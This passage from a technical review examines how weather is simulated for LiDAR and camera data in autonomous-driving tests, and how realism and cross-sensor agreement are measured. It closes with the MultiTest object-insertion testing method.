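P₀ is the power of the pulse, ρ is the reflectivity of the surface, R is its distance, ψ is the angle between the beam and a line perpendicular to the surface, and C is a constant that depends on the sensor. Doubling the distance cuts the returned power to a quarter, and a surface tilted by 60 degrees returns half as much power as one facing the beam. The power returned from a flat road falls faster, with the cube of the distance, because cos ψ equals h/R for a LiDAR at height h.

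The return strength stored in a point cloud is often a corrected value, and Hahner and colleagues had to undo the manufacturer's correction before they could apply the formula. *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles* (Anand, Lohani and colleagues, 2026) models return strength by dividing by the distance R rather than R², so doubling the distance halves the value instead of quartering it. A tester therefore can't simply copy strengths from one simulator or sensor to another.

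When the returned power falls below the sensor's noise level, the beam yields no point. Its cell in the range image stays empty, as it would if the beam had gone into the sky, and the point cloud has no entry for it. Rain simulation has to account for these missing beams, because a raindrop can return light from a beam that would otherwise hit nothing. *REHEARSE-3D* (2025), a dataset recorded in artificial rain, therefore includes a step that identifies the beams with no return before simulating rain on a recorded scan.

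Glass lets most of a LiDAR pulse through and reflects much of the rest like a mirror. Depending on the angle, the LiDAR may measure the pane, an object behind it or a reflection. A reflected object appears behind the pane, at the distance from the LiDAR to the glass plus the distance from the glass to the object. If a shop window is 15 metres from the LiDAR and a car is 10 metres from the window, the car's reflection can show up as points 25 metres away. The camera also records the reflection, but not its distance.

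Water makes a road more like a mirror, so it reflects more of the laser light away from the vehicle. In Seeing Through Fog, a dataset of real drives in bad weather, Hahner and colleagues found that wet roads were the main cause of lost points on road surfaces. Their model calculates how much light enters the water, bounces between the water's surface and the road, and gets back out. It then averages the wet and dry reflectivities, weighted by how far water fills the texture of the road. With 0.6 millimetres of water on a texture 1.2 millimetres deep, the two count equally. The model deletes any point whose new strength is below the noise level. In a camera image, the same road may gain bright streaks under street lamps, so a generator that adds puddles to the image should also remove points from the LiDAR scan.

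### Why weather doesn't carry over from image to LiDAR

Darkness and glare mainly harm the camera, which depends on ambient light. A LiDAR emits its own infrared light and works about as well at night, although strong sunlight adds some noise. If a generator changed only the lighting of a sunny street from day to night, the original LiDAR scan would still roughly fit. It would not fit the night images of Zarei and colleagues, which also change the surroundings.

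Fog harms both sensors, but by different amounts. The usual formula for a foggy image, which both Mohamed and Huang and Panwar and colleagues use, is

I = J e^(−ad) + A (1 − e^(−ad))

J is the pixel's colour in clear air, d the distance to the surface it shows, A the colour of the fog and a the attenuation coefficient, which measures how dense the fog is. As d grows, the object's own light fades and the colour of the fog replaces it. Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021), in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, derive the loss for LiDAR. A share e^(−aR) of the pulse survives the trip to an object at distance R, and the same share of the reflected light survives the trip back, so

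P_fog = e^(−2aR) P_clear

If a is 0.03 per metre and R is 50 metres, the exponent is −3 and about 5% of the clear-air signal remains. Visibility, the distance at which an object's contrast in the image drops to 5%, is roughly 3/a, or 100 metres here. The table uses FogDrive's three fog densities and, like these simulations, assumes that a is the same for visible and laser light.

| Visibility | a (per metre) | Object's light left in the image at 50 m | LiDAR signal left at 50 m |
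|---|---|---|---|
| 165 m | 0.018 | 41% | 17% |
| 100 m | 0.03 | 22% | 5% |
| 50 m | 0.06 | 5% | 0.25% |

In clear air, the power a LiDAR receives from an object falls with the square of the distance, so a return that fog has cut to 5% at 50 metres is as weak as a clear-air return from the same object at 224 metres. A car could therefore be faintly visible in a foggy image but return no LiDAR points. The percentage of signal remaining isn't enough to predict which sensor will stop working first, because that also depends on each sensor's noise level.

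### Fog simulation and real fog

Fog also creates false points, because its droplets scatter some of the pulse straight back, mostly from close to the sensor. For each recorded point, the 2021 simulation by Hahner and colleagues compares the weakened return from the object with the strongest return from the fog. If the object's return is stronger, only the point's strength changes. Otherwise, the program moves the point towards the sensor, to where the fog's return peaks, with some random variation. This comparison explains why false points in real scans appear over open ground beside the road but rarely in front of a nearby hillside, whose return is stronger than the fog's.

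To test the simulation, Hahner and colleagues trained five detectors with and without simulated fog and ran them on 786 real scenes in dense fog. Training with simulated fog raised average precision for cars by 1.0 to 4.6 points. PV-RCNN, the best detector trained only on clear weather, scored 77.1 in clear weather and 46.0 in dense fog, and training on simulated fog raised its dense-fog score to 47.4. The simulated scans are therefore useful for training, but the gains are weaker evidence that the scans match real fog, especially since the researchers set the reflectivity by hand to make the return strengths resemble those in real foggy scans.

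FogDrive and Mohamed and Huang's Clear2Fog still use this method, combining it with the image formula so that one visibility value controls the fog in both the images and the LiDAR data. Neither has a strong check of its LiDAR fog. In 440 comparisons, people preferred Clear2Fog's foggy images to those of an established method 93% of the time, but for LiDAR fog, Mohamed and Huang only compare an example scene visually. Panwar and colleagues advise validating any FogDrive result on real measurements.

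Visibility may also be too simple a description of fog. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) replaces the visibility-based estimate of scattering with one calculated from droplet sizes. The two estimates gave comparable detection results in moderate fog, but droplet sizes mattered more in dense fog.

Real fog is also patchy, whereas the simulation assumes the same density everywhere. In *Fog-FWL*, Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026) used a fog machine to put patches of fog between a LiDAR and vehicles 10 to 20 metres away in a car park. Their sensor stored the full waveform, which is all the light that returned over time, before software reduced it to points. They could therefore check whether the strongest return from each beam aimed at a vehicle came from that vehicle.

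In the hardest condition, with less than 40% of the objects' clear-air signal left, the strongest return came from the object for only 11.6% of the beams. Even a sensor that kept the three strongest returns would have captured the object for only 34.9%. In the moderate condition, 40 to 70% of the signal was left. At 15 metres, that loss weakens a return no more than moving the vehicle to 24 metres in clear air would, yet the object gave the strongest return for only 26.4% of the beams. Light scattered back by the fog therefore probably caused most of the missed returns. A simulation that modelled the signal loss correctly but not the scattering would leave far too many points on these vehicles.

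Ikeda and colleagues also built a simulator that adds drifting plumes of fog to CARLA scenes and calculates how light scatters through them. They have used it to make 12,000 training frames but have not yet reported how well detectors trained on them work in the real fog. Their recordings come from an experimental sensor, machine-made fog and nearby vehicles, so the percentages may not apply to commercial LiDARs on a foggy motorway.

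### Snow, rain and learned weather

Snowflakes are larger and sparser than fog droplets, and they affect only some beams. The 2022 simulation by Hahner and colleagues scatters opaque spheres around the sensor, with sizes and numbers that depend on the snowfall rate, and calculates what fraction of each beam every flake blocks. The object and the flakes each produce an echo, and the program keeps the strongest. Echo power falls with the square of the distance, so a close flake can return a stronger echo than a distant object even if it blocks very little of the beam. For example, a flake with a reflectivity of 0.9 that covers 1% of the beam at 5 metres returns an echo nearly twice as strong as that of a surface with a reflectivity of 0.5 facing the sensor at 50 metres. The LiDAR then records a point 5 metres away and misses the surface, while the flake may be barely visible in the camera image.

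Even within LiDAR, simulating one kind of bad weather can be a poor substitute for simulating another. In tests on 1,404 real scenes with heavy snowfall, training with simulated snow and wet ground improved the average precision of all seven detectors by 0.5 to 2.1 points. Training with the 2021 fog simulation lowered PV-RCNN's score from 39.7 to 38.2, and most of the other detectors gained little or nothing from it.

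Anand and colleagues first use a physical simulation to add false points and remove weak ones. A neural network then adjusts the strengths of the remaining simulated returns to resemble real recordings, with a penalty for departing too far from the physical formula. They report that the Kullback-Leibler divergence between simulated and real strength distributions (zero for identical distributions) was 0.27 for snow with the network and 10.48 with physics alone, but these figures aren't comparable. For the first, the network reproduced strengths in scans from the same real dataset, while the second compares a simulated city with real streets and so includes every difference between the two places.

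Their detection test on real snow is more informative. The table gives PV-RCNN's average precision for cars, at an IoU threshold of 0.7, when trained on different data.

| Training data | Average precision on real snow |
|---|---|
| 4,000 simulated scans, physics only | 4.1 |
| 4,000 simulated scans, learned strengths | 6.0 |
| 2,000 real scans | 29.6 |
| 2,000 real and 2,000 simulated, physics only | 30.4 |
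| 2,000 real and 2,000 simulated, learned strengths | 37.7 |
| 4,000 real scans | 45.2 |

The learned strengths clearly helped when combined with real scans. The simulated scans were almost useless on their own, although differences between the simulated and real streets could explain much of that. Anand and colleagues had no labelled dataset of real rain, so they tested on simulated rain, which can't show whether the method works in real rain.

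Most rain simulations also model individual particles. The one in *DenoiseCP-Net* (2025) fills the sensor's field of view with drops up to 6 millimetres across, traces the beams through them and uses the share of hits to decide which points to change. To check such a model, researchers can record artificial rain and simulate the same rate. REHEARSE-3D does this at 10, 25 and 50 millimetres per hour. But the actual rate can differ from the test site's setting. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) cites measurements at CARISSMA, an outdoor test site, where those three settings produced averages of about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2 millimetres per hour. A simulation that matched scans taken there at the highest setting would therefore reproduce rain of about 31 millimetres per hour, not 50. The rate also doesn't specify the sizes of the drops or how they are spread over the site.

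Some recent generators learn the effects of weather from recordings. *WeatherGen* (2025) reports that its scans resemble real ones recorded in dense fog, heavy snow and rain more closely than scans from several physical simulators do. That comparison doesn't show whether a generated scan would match a particular image.

*Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026) describes a model that generates both camera images and LiDAR from a scene layout and a text description. When the researchers changed only the sentence about the weather, rain cut the share of beams with a return from 58.7% to 43.4% and left gaps in the scanned road surface, as a wet road would. Fog removed returns beyond 50 metres but kept much of the nearby road. The average strength of the returns rose in fog, possibly because the weakest ones had disappeared. The test covered one highway scene and compared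 generated scans only with each other, so it doesn't show whether real rain on that road would remove the same share of returns.

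## How realism and agreement between sensors are measured

Researchers use realism scores to compare generated data with real recordings. The Cosmos weather test did not include this comparison. They use agreement scores to compare a scene's images with its LiDAR scan. Even if both scores are good, a detector may fail on the generated data but not on the road, so testers also need to check the failure itself.

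### Realism scores

The most common score for images is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A program passes real and generated images through Inception-v3, a network trained to classify photographs, and records the network's internal features for each image. It then compares the mean and covariance of the features in the two sets. Gao and colleagues, who used FID to evaluate images with inserted cars, give the formula as

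FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^(1/2))

Here μ_r and μ_g are the mean features of the real and generated images. The matrices Σ_r and Σ_g describe how the features vary together, and Tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. A lower FID is better. With one feature, the formula reduces to (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)², where σ is the standard deviation. If the real images had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and the generated ones had 11 and 4, the FID would be 1 + 4 = 5.

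Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) applies the same calculation to video clips. Its features come from I3D, a network trained to recognise actions, so they depend on motion as well as appearance. Fréchet Range Distance (FRD) applies the calculation to LiDAR range images, with features from RangeNet++, which labels LiDAR points by class. A variant, Fréchet point cloud distance (FPD), uses a network that takes 3D points as input.

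These scores all compare collections of data, so they depend on which real recordings the researchers choose. Real photographs of fog would have a poor FID if the comparison set showed only sunny streets. In *Generating Risky Samples with Conformity Constraints via Diffusion Models*, Yu, Zou and colleagues generated images that a classifier gets wrong and computed FID against real images that it had also got wrong. This is a fairer comparison than one with ordinary images.

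Chamfer distance compares two individual point clouds, A and B:

CD(A, B) = (1/|A|) Σ_a min_b ‖a − b‖² + (1/|B|) Σ_b min_a ‖a − b‖²

For each point in A, the program finds the nearest point in B and squares the distance between them. It averages these squares, does the same from B to A, and adds the two averages. Some versions leave out the squaring. Measuring realism this way requires a real scan of the same scene.

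Papers on LiDAR generation often report two further scores, both lower when generated scans match real ones more closely. Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far two distributions are from their average, and is zero if they are identical. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the similarity between real and generated scans with the similarity among scans within each set.

### Wrong objects in data with good scores

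One wrong object hardly changes a score such as FID, which is computed over a large collection. Suppose 1,000 generated images are each described by one feature, whose mean and standard deviation (2) match those of real images. If a malformed pedestrian moves one image's feature value from the mean to 10 units away, the mean shifts by 0.01 and the standard deviation rises by about 0.025. The FID rises from zero to about 0.0007. If all 1,000 values shifted by 10 units in the same direction, it would rise to 100.

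Chamfer distance has the same weakness within a single scan. Suppose 30 of a scan's 30,000 points lie on a pedestrian. The generated scan lacks these points, and its nearest points to them are half a metre away. The missing pedestrian adds only 30 × 0.25/30,000 = 0.00025 square metres to the distance. If the pedestrian were there but every point were 5 centimetres out of place, the distance could be as high as 0.005 square metres, 20 times as much.

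*WorldLens* (Liang, Kong and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of driving-video generators, includes scores for individual objects. To measure subject fidelity, the researchers cropped each vehicle and pedestrian from the video and recorded how confidently a classifier recognised it. They also ran BEVFusion, a 3D object detector trained on real data, on the generated scenes. The table gives BEVFusion's nuScenes detection score, which combines mAP with errors in properties such as position, size and heading.

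| Generator | FVD (lower is better) | Vehicle fidelity | Pedestrian fidelity | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagicDrive | 222.00 | 26.16% | 49.45% | 22.41% |
| DreamForge | 189.76 | 26.97% | 77.13% | 26.71% |
| X-Scene | 179.74 | 24.03% | 55.42% | 29.89% |
| DriveDreamer-2 | 127.07 | 24.23% | 55.69% | 30.90% |
| OpenDWM | 90.42 | 34.04% | 56.65% | 21.96% |
| DiST-4D | 58.08 | 28.02% | 50.98% | 33.22% |
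| "Empirical Max" | – | 56.10% | 97.27% | 44.72% |

The reference values in the last row probably come from real recordings. DiST-4D had the best (lowest) FVD, but the classifier was far less confident about its pedestrians than about those of DreamForge, whose FVD was more than three times as high. OpenDWM had the second-best FVD and the most recognisable vehicles, yet the detector did worst on its scenes. The vehicle classifier is not very reliable either, since its average confidence was only 56% in the reference row.

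Temporal consistency can also be high when an object is wrong, because a car with the same wrong shape in every frame can score well. Liang and colleagues measured how similar each tracked object looked from frame to frame. OpenDWM scored 83.13, almost the same as the reference score of 83.25, although its vehicles were much harder to recognise. People who watched the videos gave them average ratings of only about 2 to 3 out of 10.

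### Agreement scores

Gao and colleagues measure agreement by comparing two boxes for each object that they insert. One is its box in the image. The other comes from the object's LiDAR points, which the program encloses in a box and projects into the image. Their score, modality consistency (MC), is the average IoU of the two boxes over all inserted objects O:

MC = (1/|O|) Σ IoU(B_image, B_LiDAR)

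Suppose a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels faces the rear of a car 20 metres ahead. The rear is 2 metres wide and 1.5 metres high, so if we treat it as flat, its image box measures 100 by 75 pixels. If the LiDAR points place the car 25 metres away in the same direction, the projected box measures 80 by 60 pixels and lies inside the image box. The shared area is 4,800 pixels and the total area is 7,500, so the IoU is 0.64. The table also shows the result for a smaller distance error and for a sideways error.

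| Position of the LiDAR points | Projected box (pixels) | Shared area | Total area | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 × 75 | 7,500 | 7,500 | 1.00 |
| 2 m too far away | 91 × 68 | 6,198 | 7,500 | 0.83 |
| 5 m too far away | 80 × 60 | 4,800 | 7,500 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 m to one side | 100 × 75 | 5,625 | 9,375 | 0.60 |

A 5-metre error in distance scores better than a half-metre error sideways. The average of 0.82 that Gao and colleagues report for their own method could therefore include distance errors of a couple of metres. But correctly placed objects can also score below 1, because a box around the LiDAR points may not reach the edges of the car.

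The modality consistency score does detect gross mismatches that FID cannot. When Gao and colleagues combined an image-testing tool with a separate LiDAR-testing tool, the combination had the best FID of the five methods they compared but a modality consistency of only 0.01.

Modality consistency covers only inserted objects. *X-Drive* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the depth alignment score, which covers every part of the scene where LiDAR points fall within an image. The score compares the depths of those points, projected into the image, with the depths that Depth Anything V2, a neural network, estimates from the image alone. It is the average absolute difference in disparity, which is proportional to 1/Z, where Z is the distance in front of the camera. Lower scores are better.

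Because of this conversion, errors in nearby objects count much more than errors in distant ones. Moving a surface from 5 to 7 metres changes 1/Z by 0.057, while moving one from 40 to 42 metres changes it by 0.0012, about 48 times less. A pedestrian 40 metres away who is 2 metres out of place therefore hardly affects the score. Jointly generated data scored 1.69, compared with 2.32 for data from separate generators, but neither score is in metres.

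Two scores from *Veila* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) compare a generated LiDAR scan with the image that guided its generation. Cross-modal depth consistency compares projected LiDAR depths with Depth Anything V2's estimates from the image, and lower is better. Cross-modal semantic consistency compares the class given to each LiDAR point, such as car or road, with the class that SegFormer, an image-labelling network, assigns to the part of the image where the point projects, and higher is better. The semantic score can reveal a car in the image where the scan has only road, but it can miss a car placed at the wrong distance along the same line of sight.

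The cross-view consistency score of Liang and colleagues compares images from different cameras and does not use LiDAR. A program called LoFTR matches details where neighbouring cameras' views overlap, and the score is the sum of the confidence values for those matches. Xie and colleagues use a similar view consistency score, scaled so that real images score 1. Foggy scenes would probably score lower than clear ones even in real recordings, because they contain fewer details to match.

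Liang and colleagues report a cross-view consistency of 389.78 for DiST-4D and 211.18 for OpenDWM, against 570.75 in the reference row. They write that DiST-4D did worse than OpenDWM on this measure, which contradicts their table. DiST-4D received real frames as input, which may have improved its consistency.

### Errors from the estimators

A score based on estimated depth measures agreement with the estimator, which may be wrong. An estimator with Depth Pro's average error of 15% might place a car at 23 metres instead of 20. A correct LiDAR scan would then appear to be 3 metres off, and a scan with the same error as the estimator would get a perfect score.

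Such shared errors are plausible in Veila because a pretrained depth network also supplies some of the features that guide its LiDAR generator. If this network and Depth Anything V2 make the same mistake, the generated points may be in the wrong place and still score well.

Depth errors may be largest in the rare scenes that testers most want to generate, since depth networks are trained mostly on ordinary images. For example, if a lorry has a picture of a street on its rear doors, a depth network might place parts of the picture far behind the lorry. A correct LiDAR scan would show a flat surface and so get a poor score. Liu and colleagues built a dataset with night, fog and snow, but they report their two agreement scores only for two standard datasets, so it is unclear how well the scores work in bad weather.

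Testers could check an agreement score by computing it for real camera and LiDAR recordings made in the same conditions, which would show how much disagreement comes from the estimator and the calibration. They could then move one vehicle's LiDAR points by a known distance, such as 2 metres, and see whether the score changes noticeably. Xie and colleagues give no depth alignment score for real recordings in their main comparison, so we can tell that joint generation did better than separate generation but not how close it came to real data.

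### Checking that the labelled object is still there

A failure on generated data is valid only if the label is still correct. When a generator steers an image towards a classifier's errors, it may change the object itself. Yu and colleagues show images from two earlier methods, AdvDiffuser and AdvDiff, that were supposed to contain cats but no longer clearly did, including one that looked more like a tiger. If a classifier identifies that image as a tiger, the test records an error even though the classifier may be right.

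Their own method, RiskyDiff, tries to prevent this by adding a second term to the quantity that steers the generator:

S = ℓ(f(x), y) + λ h(x) · y_text

Here x is an estimate of the finished image, f is the classifier under test, and ℓ is its loss for the intended category y. Raising ℓ makes an error more likely. The other term uses CLIP, a model that represents images and text as comparable lists of numbers, to measure how well the image matches the category's name. The image's list is h(x), the name's list is y_text, and λ sets the weight of this term. The generator also receives a CLIP representation typical of real images in the category.

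To test whether the labels were still useful, Yu and colleagues added the generated images to the training data and retrained the classifiers. On NICO++, a dataset of objects in different settings, one classifier's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 77.9% with images from AdvDiff but rose to 85.9% with those from RiskyDiff. Wrong labels could explain the drop, but so could poor image quality, since AdvDiff also had a worse FID. In some other tests, AdvDiff's images raised accuracy slightly. The researchers do not report how many images people judged mislabelled, and they tested image classification, not driving.

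Driving images can also stop matching their labels in other ways. Zarei and colleagues kept the pixels of the original car, so steering the generator could not turn it into something else. But the generator could have added a second car to the background. A detector that found this car would be correct, but its detection would be counted as false under the original label.

In *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (ICSE 2025), Baresi, Hu and colleagues changed the weather, season or place in images from a driving simulator and tested four lane-keeping systems on the results. They checked each edited image automatically before giving it to a system. A network marks the road in the original and edited images, and the program rejects the edit if the similarity between the two road masks is below 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

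Baresi and colleagues asked people whether the road was the same in 108 pairs of images, half of which the program had accepted. At least two thirds of the participants gave the same answer for 87 pairs. Among these, the program accepted 48 valid edits and 3 invalid ones, and rejected 16 valid edits and 20 invalid ones. They report a 3% error rate because 3 of the 87 pairs were invalid but accepted. However, the program accepted 3 of the 23 invalid edits, or 13% (95% confidence interval about 3% to 34%). The figures also leave out the 21 pairs on which people disagreed, which were probably the hardest to judge.

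### Failures caused by regeneration

A detector may fail on a correctly labeled image because of flaws that the generator adds to every image. The detector in the WorldLens benchmark scored between 22% and 33% on generated versions of ordinary scenes, compared with a reference score of 45%. Many of its errors can therefore be explained without a dangerous event or bad weather.

As in the Challenger tests of planners, a tester can separate the effect of regeneration from that of the added change by regenerating the original scene without the change. Suppose a detector finds a car in 95 of 100 original images, 80 of 100 regenerated images and 60 of 100 regenerated images with added fog. Regeneration accounts for 15 lost detections and the fog for another 20. For a single failure case, the tester should repeat the unchanged regeneration with different starting noise, since one successful detection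 could be luck.

Baresi and colleagues found 600 failures (collisions or lane departures), but most came from the least realistic of their three editing methods. Instruction editing changes the whole image to follow a text command. Inpainting keeps the road and replaces everything else, and an optional refinement step then adjusts the whole image. The failure counts in the table are sums of the published results for all four lane-keeping systems.

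| Editing method | Edits rejected | Familiar conditions | Intermediate conditions | Unfamiliar conditions | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction editing | about 48% | 35 | 124 | 252 | 411 |
| Inpainting | under 1% | 12 | 24 | 61 | 97 |
| Inpainting with refinement | 12% | 22 | 20 | 50 | 92 |

Participants rated the images from instruction editing as less realistic than those from the other two methods. Baresi and colleagues suggest that this lack of realism may have caused the driving systems to fail, although the images also differed more from the systems' training data. A tester who judged the methods only by the number of failures would choose instruction editing, even though its failures are the least likely to happen on a real road.

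The familiar conditions (sunny weather, summer and afternoon) provide a rough control because the simulator's default weather is also sunny. The systems still failed 69 times in these conditions, so the editing itself probably caused some failures. But the edits also changed the scenery, so a regenerated copy of the original scene would be a cleaner comparison.

Baresi and colleagues also tested InterFuser, a driving system that uses three cameras and LiDAR, in the CARLA simulator. It had no infractions or collisions on the original images, but with edited images it ran 25 red lights and hit three vehicles. The program compared the positions of vehicles, pedestrians, signs and traffic lights before and after editing. This comparison would not detect a red light that editing had turned green or grey, so the red-light failures are credible only if the lights kept their colour.

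The LiDAR data stayed unedited in this test. Baresi and colleagues argue that the sensors still agreed because the edits preserved the important objects. Their argument is reasonable for night scenes but not for a dust storm or a newly generated forest, which would also change the LiDAR scan. Some of the collisions may have come from the sensors disagreeing.

### Comparison with real recordings

The most convincing check of a generated failure is whether the system also fails on a real recording of a similar scene. Testers need to compare results scene by scene, because failure rates can match even when the failures occur in different scenes. For example, a detector might fail on 10 of 100 real recordings and on 10 of their 100 generated counterparts. If the two sets of failures were unrelated, we would expect only one scene to appear in both.

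Liang and colleagues came close to such a comparison when they ran planners on generated and real video. They report average displacement errors of 0.53 to 0.58 for the generators and 0.51 in the reference row. They define the error as the distance between the paths a planner predicts from generated and from real video, but by that definition the error for real video compared with itself would be zero. The figures may instead measure the distance from the path the recorded car took. If so, a planner could have similar average errors on both versions of a scene and still choose different paths.

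Regulators also ask for evidence from physical tests. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, allows simulation for scenarios that are difficult to create on a test track or a public road. The 2021 text requires manufacturers to show what the simulation can cover, that it is valid for the scenario in question, and that its results correlate with physical tests. Baresi and colleagues cite the same regulation as a reason to test a wide range of driving conditions.

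EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, contains a more detailed credibility assessment. As adopted in 2022, it covers a simulation's capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose. The manufacturer must document the data and models behind the simulation, estimate its uncertainty and validate it against real measurements. A low FID would not meet these requirements. For a generated fog case, a manufacturer would need evidence that the camera, the LiDAR and the system under test respond to the simulated fog much as they do to real fog.

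## Tests that insert the same object into images and point clouds

It is hard to show that generated fog affects a camera and a LiDAR as real fog would, but easier to show this for an inserted car. Given a 3D model of the car, the same position and heading determine both how it looks to the camera and which laser beams it blocks, and the rest of the recording stays real. Gao and colleagues used this approach to build a testing tool, MultiTest. Later researchers have replaced the 3D models with generated objects.

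### One 3D model and two virtual sensors

MultiTest starts from a matching camera image and LiDAR scan in KITTI. A neural network picks out the LiDAR points that lie on the road, and the program joins them into a surface. Some older tools instead fit a flat plane to the ground, which can include pavements and median strips. The program then chooses a position and heading on the road surface for the inserted car, and rejects that placement if the car would collide with an existing object.

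Next, the program renders the car for each sensor. Blender, a 3D graphics program, draws the car through a virtual camera with the real camera's calibration, and a second network adjusts the car's colours to suit the scene. A virtual LiDAR with the real sensor's beam layout casts rays at the same 3D model to generate points. To imitate weak returns and measurement noise, the program randomly deletes a few points and shifts the others slightly.

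Finally, MultiTest merges the inserted car with the recording. It deletes the LiDAR points that the car would block from the sensor, and in the image it draws the car over only those objects that are farther away. For the image, it compares the distances to the objects' centres, which could put long vehicles in the wrong order. For example, a 12-metre lorry whose rear is 15 metres away has its centre at 21 metres, so a car inserted at 18 metres in the next lane might be drawn over the part of the lorry that should hide it. If the inserted car hides more than 90% of an existing car, MultiTest leaves the hidden car out of the scoring.

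### Getting the expected answer without new labels

To count a detector's errors on new data, testers usually need people to draw the correct boxes first. Software engineers call the lack of a known correct answer the oracle problem, and *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes it as a major bottleneck in testing self-driving systems. Metamorphic testing avoids the problem by specifying how the output should change when the input changes in a known way. In simplified notation, the rule in MultiTest is

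D(s + o) ≈ D(s) ∪ {box of o}

Here s is the seed, o is the inserted car and D gives the detector's list of boxes. After the insertion, the detector should output the same boxes as before, plus one for the new car. The new car's box is known because the program inserted the car. Boxes may shift slightly without breaking the rule, so Gao and colleagues use average precision to measure agreement.

As stated, this rule needs no human labels, but it can't reveal a car that the detector misses both before and after the insertion. MultiTest's algorithm also loads KITTI's existing labels for the seed and adds the new car's box to them. Nobody has to label the edited scenes, but the method still needs human labels for the originals.

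### Searching for insertions that cause errors

Many insertions are easy for a detector, so MultiTest keeps only those that raise an error score:

Score = 0.5 M + 0.25 F + 0.25 L

Each missed object adds 1 − d/d_max to M, where d is its distance from the LiDAR and d_max is the sensor's maximum range. Each false detection adds the same term to F, multiplied by the detector's confidence. L is 1 minus the IoU of the worst remaining box. If d_max is 100 metres, missing a car at 20 metres adds 0.4 to the score, while missing one at 80 metres adds 0.1. A false detection at 20 metres with a confidence of 0.9 adds 0.18.

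In the main experiments, the program tries up to five positions for each car and inserts up to three cars per scene. An insertion can raise the score without causing a failure. For example, if the worst box's IoU drops from 0.85 to 0.80, the score rises by 0.0125, although both values are well above the threshold for a correct detection.

In a separate trial on 50 seeds, with up to ten tries per car, the program raised the score with one car in 70% to 92% of the seeds, depending on the detector. It did so with three cars in only about half of them. Busy city streets were the hardest because they left little room for another car.

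### Errors by detector and type

The main experiment used 200 KITTI seeds and 1,674 car models from ShapeNet, a library of 3D objects. Gao and colleagues tested three fusion detectors, a LiDAR-only detector called Second and a camera-only detector called Cascade R-CNN. They ran each experiment five times and ignored detections with a confidence of 0.5 or less. The table gives the results for 3D detection, so it leaves out the camera-only detector. The drop in AP is from the original data to the edited scenes.

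| Detector | Type | Drop in AP (points) | Missed | Misplaced | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPNet | Deep fusion | 10.3 | 49 | 11 | 9 |
| CLOCs | Late fusion | 22.6 | 153 | 24 | 39 |
| FConv | Weak fusion | 32.3 | 178 | 86 | 81 |
| Second | LiDAR only | 26.0 | 51 | 21 | 71 |
| Average, guided search | | 22.8 | 108 | 36 | 50 |
| Average, random insertion | | 9.0 | 72 | 35 | 45 |

The search mainly found more missed cars and hardly changed the number of misplaced or false boxes. False detections were nearly as common (43 on average) when Gao and colleagues used two unrelated single-sensor tools instead of MultiTest. Many of them were therefore probably already in the seeds. For 2D boxes in the image, AP fell by 18.5 points on average, with 80 missed cars, 45 misplaced boxes and only 2 false detections.

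Like F-PointNet, FConv looks for objects only where an image detector has drawn a box, so it can't find a car that the image detector misses. Its many missed cars are consistent with that weakness. But only one detector of each fusion type was tested, and the search ran separately for each detector, so the detectors faced different scenes.

Two of the fusion detectors also missed about three times as many cars as the LiDAR-only one, which is odd. This is possibly because the edited pictures were less natural than the simulated LiDAR points and caused errors on the camera side of the fusion. A tester could check this by replacing a real car with a rendered one of the same shape in the same place, but Gao and colleagues report no such control.

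### Agreement matters more than image quality

Gao and colleagues compared MultiTest with simpler ways to insert a car. One was copy and paste, which takes a car's pixels and LiDAR points from another KITTI recording. Another combined MetaOD, which inserts objects into images, with TauLiM, which inserts them into LiDAR scans. FID measures the realism of the images, FRD measures the realism of the LiDAR scans, and modality consistency measures how much an inserted object's boxes in the two sensors overlap.

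| Method | FID (lower is better) | FRD (lower is better) | Modality consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy and paste, random position | 106.13 | 148.24 | 0.31 |
| Copy and paste, position on the road | 107.62 | 115.62 | 0.30 |
| Virtual sensors, random position | 91.34 | 111.14 | 0.83 |
| Virtual sensors, position on the road (MultiTest) | 86.89 | 88.87 | 0.82 |
| MetaOD and TauLiM | 65.57 | 133.61 | 0.01 |

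A consistency of 0.01 means the car in the image and the car in the LiDAR scan almost never overlapped, so a fusion detector's failure on such data would be little evidence of how it handles a real car. The combination is also an easy baseline to beat, because the two tools placed their objects independently.

Copy and paste does better because the image and the LiDAR points come from the same real car, but it can rotate only the points. A car photographed from behind therefore still shows its rear in the image when its points face sideways. MultiTest avoids this mismatch by rendering both the image and the points from the same 3D model. Choosing a sensible position hardly affected consistency between the two, so a car in an impossible place can score just as well if it appears there in both.

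Gao and colleagues suggest that the mismatched combination had the best FID because MetaOD adds one object per image, while MultiTest may add three. When they limited MultiTest to one car, its FID improved to 62.53, slightly better than the combination's 65.57, which supports their explanation.

Sixteen people from a university computer science department also ranked 20 sets of edited scenes, each with one scene from every method except the MetaOD and TauLiM combination. Seven of them had worked on autonomous driving for more than two years. MultiTest ranked highest for natural images, natural point clouds and agreement between the two.

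### Retraining on the generated scenes

To test whether the scenes could improve detectors, Gao and colleagues generated 1,000 scenes for each detector, retrained it with 200 of them added to its KITTI training data, and tested it on the other 800. Average AP across the 2D and 3D tests rose from 69.1 to 86.2. Training on scenes with random insertions instead raised it to 84.1, so the search contributed only about 2 points of the gain. Training on the output of MetaOD and TauLiM raised the average to 70.0 and lowered FConv's 3D score from 58.0 to 49.9.

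The retrained detectors may partly have learned what rendered cars look like. The test cars came from the same model library and renderer as the training cars, and Gao and colleagues give no scores on real recordings after retraining. The result still suggests that mismatched sensor data is poor training material for a fusion detector.

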